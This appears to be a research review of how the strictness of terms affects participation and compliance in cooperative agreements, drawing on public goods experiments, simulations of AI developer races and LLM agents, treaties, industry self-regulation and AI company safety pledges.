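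The binding minimum was clearly better than the ratchet alone, but its advantage over having no rule was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The study does not fully replicate the ratchet effect, because 57 of the 76 groups in the first two rows came from Gallier and Sturm's experiment. The ratchet also reduced contributions in the new sessions alone, but with too few groups for the difference to be statistically significant.

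### When an imposed minimum reduces giving

Even a low minimum can discourage people who would have given more. In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) asked 309 people in the Czech city of Brno to divide 1,000 korunas (about €40) between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Each person had a one-in-ten chance of having their decision carried out. They first chose freely, then chose again with a minimum contribution of 100 korunas and with one of 300.

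Average giving fell from 344 to 320 korunas under the 100-koruna minimum but rose to 411 under the 300-koruna minimum. Both minimums reduced giving by people who had previously given more than the minimum. Among those who learned that a random draw would determine the minimum, people who had given more than 100 korunas cut their average gift from 439 to 398 when the minimum was 100, and people who had given more than 300 cut theirs from 552 to 521 when it was 300. Those who had given less than the minimum mostly raised their gifts just enough to meet it. The higher minimum increased total giving because it forced many more people to increase their gifts.

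Participants also predicted what the two other people in their group would give. Those who had given more than 100 korunas expected the low minimum to reduce the others' gifts by about 20 per cent. The actual drop was less than 4 per cent. Some may have given less because they expected others to give less, but they may equally have based their predictions on their own behaviour.

The unrestricted choice always came first, so part of the drop might have occurred even without a minimum, because people were deciding a second time. Abraham and colleagues defend the fixed order by citing an earlier experiment in which the order made no difference. Unlike members of a coalition, the participants also gained nothing financially from one another's gifts, so the experiment shows how a minimum affects generosity, but not whether it would persuade a self-interested party to join.

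Letting people vote on the minimum did not prevent the loss. However, they could only choose between 100 and 300 korunas, not reject a minimum altogether, and they made their gifts before learning the result. In Magdeburg, by contrast, any member could stop the coalition from requiring more than that member had proposed.

Other experiments suggest that minimums do not always discourage giving. Abraham and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which requiring people to give at least 10 per cent of their money did not increase total contributions, but requiring at least 35 per cent did. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* reports that people with unequal resources treated required minimums as a norm for what to give. A low minimum could do harm by leading people to think a small contribution is enough, while a higher one could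 encourage them to give more.

### One commitment for everyone

A low requirement reduces what a party loses by joining, but it does not make the others do more in return. Alt and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels, who found that negotiating one common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, could produce more cooperation than negotiating separate commitments. In the ten-player model, a player who alone raises its contribution from 15 units to 16 gains 10 points but gives up 31, a net loss of 21. If all ten raise theirs together, each gains 100 points and gives up 31, a net gain of 69.

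Conditional terms therefore give self-interested players a reason to contribute that low terms alone do not, but only if players can rely on the condition. The software enforced the minimum in Magdeburg and in the more successful version of the ratchet experiment. A recommended minimum was much less effective, and about three in ten members broke their promises when they could, despite the inspections. A common commitment that drafters cannot enforce will probably achieve less than these experiments suggest.

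A common minimum also works less well when parties differ. Dannenberg and colleagues note that many treaties already impose uniform obligations, which the least willing country can keep low, and that such treaties are not necessarily strong. Suppose nine of the ten players would accept a minimum of 30 units each, but the tenth would accept only 6. If all ten join and nobody exceeds the minimum, they contribute 60 units in total. If the nine agree on 30 without the tenth, which contributes 5 units as an outsider, the total is 275.

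## Simulations of AI developers and AI agents that can commit

Unlike AI developers, the players in these experiments did not compete with one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulated a race between developers that could promise in advance to work safely.

### A race with a promise at the start

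Two developers compete for a prize, such as dominance of a market, and choose between safe and unsafe work. In the main example, a developer that works safely loses 1 point a round and moves forward one step, while one that works unsafely loses no points and moves 1.5 steps. The two also split 4 points of income each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete 100 steps wins 10,000 points, and they share the prize if they finish together. However, a developer that works unsafely may have a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

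The table shows what a developer can expect per round if the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

When the risk is between about 34 and 78 per cent, each developer does better by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both worked safely. Below that range, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because they finish sooner. Above it, safe work spreads without any agreement.

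Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safe work, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that then breaks it can be slowed down as a punishment, but one that never committed cannot. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| PS | Yes | Same as AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks the commitment |
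| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, even after promising |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |

The simulation pairs up developers from a population of 100. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, and occasionally switch at random. At low risk, most end up as AU-out, taking risks openly. PS takes over in the lower part of the middle range, where commitments therefore make the most difference, and AS-out takes over at higher risks. At a risk of 60 per cent, commitments reduced unsafe work for most strengths of punishment. At 75 and 90 per cent, safe work prevailed with or without commitments.

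Han and colleagues compared the commitment system with a race in which developers could be punished for any unsafe work. When the risk was low, effective punishment that did little harm to the punisher suppressed unsafe work that would have left both developers better off. The researchers call this over-regulation, and the commitment system avoids it because developers can decline to sign.

But the model counts only the developers' payoffs and assumes that a disaster hurts only those who took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as two unsafe developers would otherwise earn together, unsafe work would be worthwhile only at risks below about 17 per cent, half the previous limit. Some of the apparent over-regulation would then be justified.

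### Weak sanctions

Punishing a rival can slow the punisher too. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the punisher's by 0.3, to 0.7, so the punisher wins. In another, both lose 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins. The second version led to more unsafe work in the middle range, and some developers signed the agreement and cheated.

If an institution punishes instead, no developer has to slow itself down, and PS is no longer needed. The results were similar, and commitments again made safe work more common in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking where it was beneficial. Cutting the institution's penalty from 1 to 0.5 made the improvement smaller.

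A penalty has to cancel the speed a member gains by cheating. With a penalty of only 0.3, a cheat would still move at 1.2 and beat an honest partner. At a risk of 50 per cent, the cheat could expect about 61 points a round, compared with 51 for keeping its promise. If both cheated, each could expect 31, less than the 38.5 they would have had without an agreement. An agreement with such a small penalty could attract many members and leave them worse off.

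### Why developers sign

Developers have a reason to sign because whether their rivals work safely depends on it. When a PS developer meets one that refuses to commit, it works unsafely too, so the refuser can expect 38.5 points. If the PS developer worked safely anyway, the refuser could expect 76.2 points and would have no reason to sign. Leaving refusers unpunished prevents over-regulation but does nothing to attract members. The sanctions on developers that sign make them keep their commitment.

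Requiring both developers to agree sets the participation threshold at full membership, so nobody can benefit from the agreement while staying outside it. A third developer would bring back free-riding. If two signed and worked safely, the third could win the prize by working unsafely, and if the agreement lapsed because the third hadn't signed, nobody would work safely. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give similar results but leave agreements among several developers to future work.

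The model also has only one standard of safe work, so it doesn't test whether a lower requirement attracts more members. Reducing the cost of safe work would probably make little difference by itself, since halving it would raise the payoff of two safe developers only from 51 to 51.5. Even if a lower standard let developers work faster, a lone safe developer would still miss the prize unless that developer could keep up with an unsafe rival.

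*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) examined whether rewards could bring in more members. In this simpler game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Two players who sign and comply therefore gain 1 point each, but they split the cost of setting up the agreement. Joining is worthwhile only if that cost is below 2 points. Fines cannot raise this limit, because those who refuse to join never pay them. A reward of 2 points for each player who complies raises the limit to 6 points.

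Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining often increased cooperation, especially when the institution spent the rest on fines and the agreement was expensive to set up. Spending too much on these rewards left too little to enforce compliance, and players who signed and then cheated came to dominate. These results assume that a point of reward costs the institution no more than a point of punishment. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive when most players comply.

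### How many must join

The same group of researchers has also studied agreements among more than two players. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts simulated groups of five in which some players propose an agreement and pay to arrange it. The proposers contribute only if enough of the group agree to contribute. Otherwise they refuse to play, and nobody gets anything.

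The threshold needed depends on the return on contributions. Suppose each contribution is multiplied by r and divided equally among the five players. If arranging the agreement costs anything, the paper's formula implies that the threshold must be greater than 6 − r for proposers to hold their own against players who refuse to commit. The threshold must therefore be at least three players if r is 4, four if r is 3, and all five if r is 2.

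These thresholds are higher than members need to break even. If r is 2, three contributors each gain 0.2 of a contribution before the cost of arranging the agreement, but the two outsiders each gain 1.2. Others would then copy the outsiders. A higher threshold gives outsiders fewer chances to benefit, as it did in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment with human players.

The threshold should also be higher when the agreement is more expensive to arrange. Heavier penalties for cheating made little difference beyond a certain point. If r is 4 and the arrangement costs a quarter of a contribution, the formula implies that compensation of about 15 per cent of a contribution is enough to deter cheats. Members could tolerate some cheating in short agreements but had to be stricter in long ones.

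*Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2015) compares paying to limit outsiders' access to the benefit with refusing to play whenever anyone stays out. Limiting access worked better, especially in larger groups. But it makes the public good more like a club good, which is difficult if the benefit is a lower risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. Refusing to play is also difficult for AI developers, because the race continues even if the agreement fails.

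### Language models that choose an institution

In newer simulations, AI language models read the rules and make their own choices. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. It could then contribute up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. The instructions did not tell the agents what to aim for.

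Some were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The o3-mini model was tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
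| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |

In the human experiment that inspired the game, 92.9 per cent of participants chose sanctions by the end, and contributions averaged 18.3 tokens. Reasoning models contributed less than other models, but free-riding varied widely among them, and the results for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each come from a single run. Models that joined more often did not always contribute more. At the medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed less than GPT-4o-mini, which joined only 59 per cent of the time.

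These joining rates provide little evidence about free-riding on an agreement from outside, because each group kept the benefits of its own pool. The agents chose between two groups, neither of which required a contribution, although members of one could be punished for giving too little.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that newer models usually failed to cooperate, whether or not they used reasoning. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike the agents in the 2025 study, they were told to maximise their own points. They played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Their payoffs averaged 7 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100 is the payoff if everybody does.

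In other versions, the agents could propose agreements and vote on them. Contracts that set payments between players based on what they did raised the average to 80. Agreements that let agents hand their decision to a mediator, whose choice depended on how many others had done the same, raised the average to 70. Like a participation threshold, a mediator can make one player's cooperation conditional on everyone else's. The software carried out the contracts and the mediators' decisions, so agents didn't have to trust one another to comply. Letting agents see one another's past behaviour while changing partners helped much less, with averages of 23 to 32.

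The same model can behave very differently across experiments. GPT-4o contributed more than two-thirds of its tokens in the 2025 study but free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game used by Tewolde and colleagues. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-preview never cooperated in a public goods game with punishment until they could exchange non-binding messages, and then cooperated fully.

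No published experiment with language-model agents appears to vary the required contribution. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) comes closest. It varied the return on contributions in groups of three agents that played for ten rounds. Agents cooperated more when the return was higher, as did the students in Burger and Kolstad's experiment. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), there is almost no research on how larger groups of agents form coalitions.

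### What simulated agents can show about companies

Simulations can reveal flaws in an agreement's design. If developers gain by cheating even when every violation is detected, as they do in the race model with a weak penalty, the same terms are unlikely to work where violations are harder to detect. But the race model cannot show how likely a disaster is or how much a company values its reputation. It also simulates 100 developers copying one another over many races, but only a handful of developers build frontier AI, and they may race only once.

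Language-model agents can choose strategies that the researcher did not specify, but they are a poor substitute for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 openly available models with results from human experiments. In a public goods game, first-round contributions were close to the human average for eight of the 11 models with enough data, but by the tenth round this was true of none. Allowing punishment increases contributions among people, but it reduced them in four of the nine models that could be compared. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment did not increase cooperation, regardless of model size.

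Trivial changes to the instructions could matter as much as incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, listing the two options in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The models may also repeat what they have read about famous experiments. To test this, Bin Tareaf changed a bargaining game so that rejecting an offer guaranteed 40 points. Only one of the 12 models reliably rejected offers below 40 and accepted offers above it.

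Unlike companies, these agents had no shareholders, lawyers or regulators to consider. The experiments are more relevant to AI agents that might negotiate for a company, but even there the results may not hold with another model or a differently worded prompt.

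## The record of treaties and industry schemes

The agents in those simulations could lose only points, while governments and companies sign agreements that affect their budgets, voters and customers. Researchers have compared the terms of many of these agreements with who joined and what happened afterward. But nobody assigned the terms at random, so the large membership of some modest treaties doesn't show how many would have joined on stricter terms.

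### Good compliance with easy terms

By the mid-1990s, several scholars of international agreements, including Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had concluded that states usually keep to their treaties and that the threat of punishment is not a major reason. They blamed most violations on vague wording, governments' limited capacity, or economic and social changes beyond anyone's control. Downs and colleagues agreed that states usually comply, but argued that this is because most treaties require them to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway, so a state gains little by cheating.

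Some of their examples come from nuclear arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and the later SALT II treaty left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They say the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also required little change, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it.

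Downs and his co-authors cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect the sea from pollution, as an example of the harm easy terms can do. The countries reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the few limits that remained. Pollution increased, dolphin hunting continued, and fishing crews widely ignored a ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. Downs and his co-authors call the result an embarrassing failure, but the example is weaker than it seems. Their whole account relies on one magazine article, the ban on nets came from the European Union rather than the plan, and pollution might have increased even more without the plan.

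If Downs and his co-authors are right, an ambitious treaty without enforcement should produce many violations. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships from 1923, fits this prediction. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to explain by vague wording. The START treaty on nuclear weapons fits less well, because it reduced warheads by 40 per cent without strong enforcement. Downs and his co-authors concede that such treaties exist, but they doubt that START was as deep as it appears, since judging it by that reduction assumes that the Soviet Union would have survived and kept building weapons. Their doubt is reasonable, but the baseline is so uncertain that almost any counterexample could be dismissed in the same way.

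The rules on oil tankers are more informative because they changed over time. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged three to thirty times the limit, or more. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which were expensive to install and reduced the space for cargo. Almost all owners complied despite the expense, because violations had become easy to detect and punish. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

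Downs and his co-authors also suggest that a small group of committed states might agree on deeper terms and enforce them. They say nobody knows whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and bringing everyone together.

### Kyoto and Paris

Kyoto set binding cuts for 37 countries, while the looser Paris Agreement has 195 signatories. These figures don't show whether asking less of each member attracts more members, because the first counts only the Kyoto members that had to make cuts. Bernauer and colleagues record 109 ratifications of Kyoto by the end of 2006, so most of its members had no cuts to make.

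The move from Kyoto to Paris raised the requirement for China, India and most other developing countries, which went from having no target to choosing their own. It lowered the requirement only for the countries that were asked to make binding cuts under Kyoto. Among these, the United States is the clearest case of a country that refused the stricter treaty and joined the looser one. Much of the growth from 37 to 195 therefore came from countries that were asked for more than before, and it provides little evidence about what happens when negotiators lower a requirement.

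Expectations about who would join may also have shaped the terms. Harstad points out that developing countries were growing in importance and that some countries that had accepted cuts for Kyoto's first period were unwilling to continue with that type of treaty.

Harstad cites Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer, who suspected that many governments would use the vagueness of the Paris Agreement to limit what they offered. We cannot tell from the number of signatures whether they were right. Depth is especially hard to estimate when countries choose their own targets, because a country can pledge what it already plans to do.

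### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues read 211 global environmental treaties and protocols to look for a pattern across many more agreements. They recorded whether each contained features such as numerical targets or a procedure for settling disputes, and counted how many countries had ratified it by the end of 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180.

The study uses a negative binomial regression, a statistical model designed for counts that vary widely. The model estimates how much each feature changes the number of ratifications when the other features stay the same, adjusting for the treaty's subject and how long countries had had to ratify it. The table shows the main results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

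| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

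Treaties with numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. If all members are alike, a target makes up for the missing members once it raises each remaining member's extra effort by about 43 per cent.

The comparison is between treaties with a numerical target and treaties without one, so the result does not show what happens when negotiators lower a target. The researchers tried to grade the treaties more finely but could not do so reliably, so a target of 5 per cent counts the same as one of 50 per cent.

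Monitoring and enforcement had no detectable effect on membership, but the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of a fifth of the members. Bernauer and colleagues suspect that many enforcement clauses in environmental treaties exist only on paper, in which case governments had little reason to avoid them. The finding gives some reassurance that the enforcement treaties usually contain does not deter states from joining, but it does not show that states would accept severe penalties.

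The largest estimate, for assistance to developing countries, is too high to take literally, because it implies that adding such assistance to a treaty with 30 members would bring the total to 224, more than the number of countries in the world. It is still plausible that assistance raises membership, and the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, which had the most to gain. The Montreal Protocol combines numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund that helps developing countries phase out the harmful chemicals, and 164 countries had ratified it. The Convention on Migratory Species has no numerical targets or enforcement, but it offers no such help and had 59 ratifications.

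These figures may be a poor guide for someone drafting a new treaty, because negotiators may have set each treaty's terms according to what countries would accept. Suppose ten countries face two problems. All ten would accept a cut of 30 per cent for the first, but no more than 5 per cent for the second. Negotiators who want everyone to join set the terms at those levels, and all ten countries join both treaties. A researcher comparing the two would find that the treaty six times as demanding had just as many members. Yet if the negotiators had demanded 30 per cent for the second problem, no country would have joined.

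Bernauer and colleagues respond that if negotiators fitted every treaty to its likely members in this way, the number of ratifications would hardly vary, but it varies enormously. They also found similar results in separate analyses of rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks make an extreme version of the problem unlikely, but negotiators could still distort the comparison by adjusting terms imperfectly or for only some countries. The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. They add that treaties needing many developing countries to join are the most likely to offer assistance, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of assistance.

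### Different terms for different members

Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol set different emissions requirements for different members. Gilligan illustrates why this matters with five countries that pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2. Each wants the others to emit nothing. One of the four proposes a treaty, which can set a different limit for each member. The table compares a treaty that includes all five with one that leaves out the heavy polluter.

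| Emissions | No treaty | Four members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other light polluters | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the heavy polluter leads three of the others to cut more. They benefit from its reduction, so the proposer can demand more of them in return without driving them away. The heavy polluter gets easier terms, cutting by a third while the three cut by 89 per cent. Gilligan's argument therefore supports asking less of a reluctant party but not relaxing the terms for everybody else.

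The conflict between wide membership and strict terms returns when all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from most to least eager, choose a common policy by majority vote. The sixth country's preference wins. If only the five most eager take part, the third country's preference wins, and the policy is stricter. Gilligan finds examples in European integration, where members have often adopted a single policy. The European Community's common external tariff forced some members to raise their tariffs on imports, including frozen chicken from the United States, which retaliated. A single currency also rules out separate terms, and governments discussed letting a committed core go first.

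In this example, the heavy polluter would be better off outside the four-member treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts while still emitting 2 units. It joins because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts, though he admits that real treaties seldom require this. Separate terms stop a reluctant member from weakening everyone else's obligations, but they do not remove its incentive to free-ride.

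### Growth and depth in world trade

Gilligan also points to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947. Its founders admitted protectionist countries rather than exclude them for fear that they would weaken the agreement. India, one of the most protectionist, was an early member. But an agreement that starts with many members and demanding terms can still weaken as it grows.

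In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021), Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge looked for such a decline in the GATT and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They measured depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members. Their main data are 681,086 observations of trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. They controlled for lasting differences between pairs, year-to-year changes in each country, and membership of smaller trade agreements.

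When the GATT had only ten members, membership raised trade between two of them by about 20 per cent. The effect shrank as more countries joined, and by around 1964, when there were about 60 members, it was no longer detectable. When the WTO began with 98 members, the effect was about 48 per cent, but it had faded in the same way by 2005, when there were about 148 members.

Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline to deciding by consensus. Every new member gained a veto over new rules, so the organisation could not prohibit the other ways governments found to protect their industries once they could no longer use tariffs. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling. The WTO ended that practice, but any member can still block the appointment of judges to its appeals body. The United States did so until, by December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case.

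The evidence that an agreement's effect declines as membership grows is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. The WTO's effect faded in all three types of model. In the second type, which includes pairs of countries that did not trade at all, the GATT had no positive effect at any size. In the third, the GATT's effect started much larger and fell as membership grew, but never disappeared.

Membership grew in most years, so anything else that gradually made membership less valuable would look like an effect of the organisation's size. Controls for each country in each year remove changes that affect all of a country's trade, but not changes in the value of membership itself. For example, if members gradually lowered their tariffs for outsiders too, membership would have become less valuable even if nobody had joined. Later members may also have been countries whose trade responded less to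 membership.

The study examines how new members affect depth and does not test whether lower demands attract them. The history of the two organisations is evidence against that idea. Bearce and colleagues note that countries joining later have generally had to accept stricter terms, but they still joined. Membership gave them access to other members' markets, which is a club good.

### Responsible Care

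Companies' voluntary schemes also offer their members a benefit, usually a better reputation. The American chemical industry badly needed one by the late 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful firms suffered. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a scheme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

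Trade associations don't usually regulate their own members, since firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. Nash found that environmental codes appeared only in industries that the public and government regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Because these industries already had a reputation problem, the results of their codes may not carry over to other industries.

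Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance targets. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could start with office paper. Firms assessed their own progress without outside checks, and by the time of the first major study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

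That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It measured performance using the emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that facilities had to report to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and its part of the industry.

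Despite the undemanding terms, only 130 firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, roughly a tenth of the total. But they were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the facilities. Firms with well-known names and those that specialised in chemicals were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

So were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists adverse selection, free-riding and moral hazard among the main difficulties for such schemes. Adverse selection means that a scheme attracts the wrong members. A firm with a poor record gains from looking like its cleaner competitors, and if nobody checks what it does, it can join without changing much. Moral hazard is the risk that the firm then makes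 less effort because the scheme protects it from criticism.

King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. Dirtier firms had chosen to join, so comparing members' emissions with non-members' in a single year would have been misleading. King and Lenox therefore measured each firm's improvement from one year to the next, and in some models they also removed lasting differences between firms. This deals with the most obvious form of selection, but it does not rule out that firms joined just when they expected trouble reducing their emissions. In that case, the scheme might have helped them without the comparison showing it.

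The scheme might also have helped non-members. Its codes called for members to inspect their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and non-members may have faced pressure to match members' promises. Either effect would narrow the gap between the two groups. But dirtier firms usually have more easy improvements to make, so the lack of faster progress among members is a poor result for a scheme that was supposed to spread good practice.

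The researchers contrast Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear power plants. The nuclear industry's own institute inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. An ordinary trade association has more difficulty punishing its members, because an agreement among competitors to penalise one of them can be illegal under competition law.

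### Adding audits

The chemical industry later tightened its scheme. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme verified by outsiders. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that directly credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He argues that effective schemes need both impartial checks on compliance and something to discipline their members, either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

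These changes show that an association can raise its demands after firms have joined, but not that the firms then polluted less. A before-and-after comparison would have to allow for the general improvement in the industry, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private standards, many national chemical associations do not make Responsible Care a condition of membership, and some countries' programmes are much less rigorous than Canada's. Membership may therefore require more of a firm in some countries than in others.

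Like Responsible Care, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 prescribes how to manage pollution without setting a limit on it, but its certified facilities must pass outside audits. Prakash and Potoski concluded in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certification did reduce facilities' pollution. The audits are a likely reason for the difference in results between the two schemes.

Selection could still explain some of the difference between audited and unaudited schemes. Audits discourage firms that expect to fail from joining, so an audited scheme may have cleaner members even if neither kind of scheme changes what firms do. Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty firms, while ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling records. A sponsor that adds audits to an unaudited scheme therefore cannot expect to match the results of an audited one, since some members might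 leave rather than be audited.

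## AI safety pledges: what was asked, who signed, what was kept

AI companies have signed several safety pledges since 2023. Most of these let each company judge its own progress, as the early version of Responsible Care did. This section compares four government-sponsored pledges. The Biden administration secured a set of commitments in 2023, and companies from several countries made another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

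| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required beyond existing practice | Probably little for the leading developers | A published method for measuring risks, and a promise to hold back a model that is too risky | Detailed measures, many of which spell out duties already in EU law | Probably little, except for companies without an outside auditor or a board committee |
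| Who checks | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | The European Commission, which enforces the law behind the code | An auditor that each company hires |
| Cost of breach | Bad publicity, possibly a consumer protection case | Bad publicity, possibly a consumer protection case | Harder proof of compliance, and fines for breaking the law itself | Bad publicity, possibly a consumer protection case |
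| Reward for joining | Reputation | Reputation | Easier proof of compliance, lighter checks | Reputation, perhaps influence over later rules |
| Signed | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta | 16 companies at first, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others; xAI in part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
| Did not sign | xAI | DeepSeek | Meta | Microsoft and Amazon |

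The entries on existing practice are the least certain, because nobody recorded what every company was doing before it signed. They rest on the judgement of people who followed the industry.

### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, helping people recognise AI-generated content and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news summary from the time, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. Fortune (2023) noted that some promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

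Eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledge as a step companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

The first round of commitments, in July, covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed and had no obligations until it overtook them. In the second round, in September, the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Membership more than doubled even though the new wording required more of companies behind the frontier. But the White House was recruiting at the time, so the growth is weak evidence of how companies respond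 to stricter terms.

### What the signatories disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the words required, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

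| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% |

By these averages, the first seven companies met 145 indicators between them, the next eight met 107 and Apple met 4. That makes 256 of 480, or 53.3 per cent, the average in the paper's results. (The abstracts of different versions give 52, 53 or 54 per cent.) OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent.

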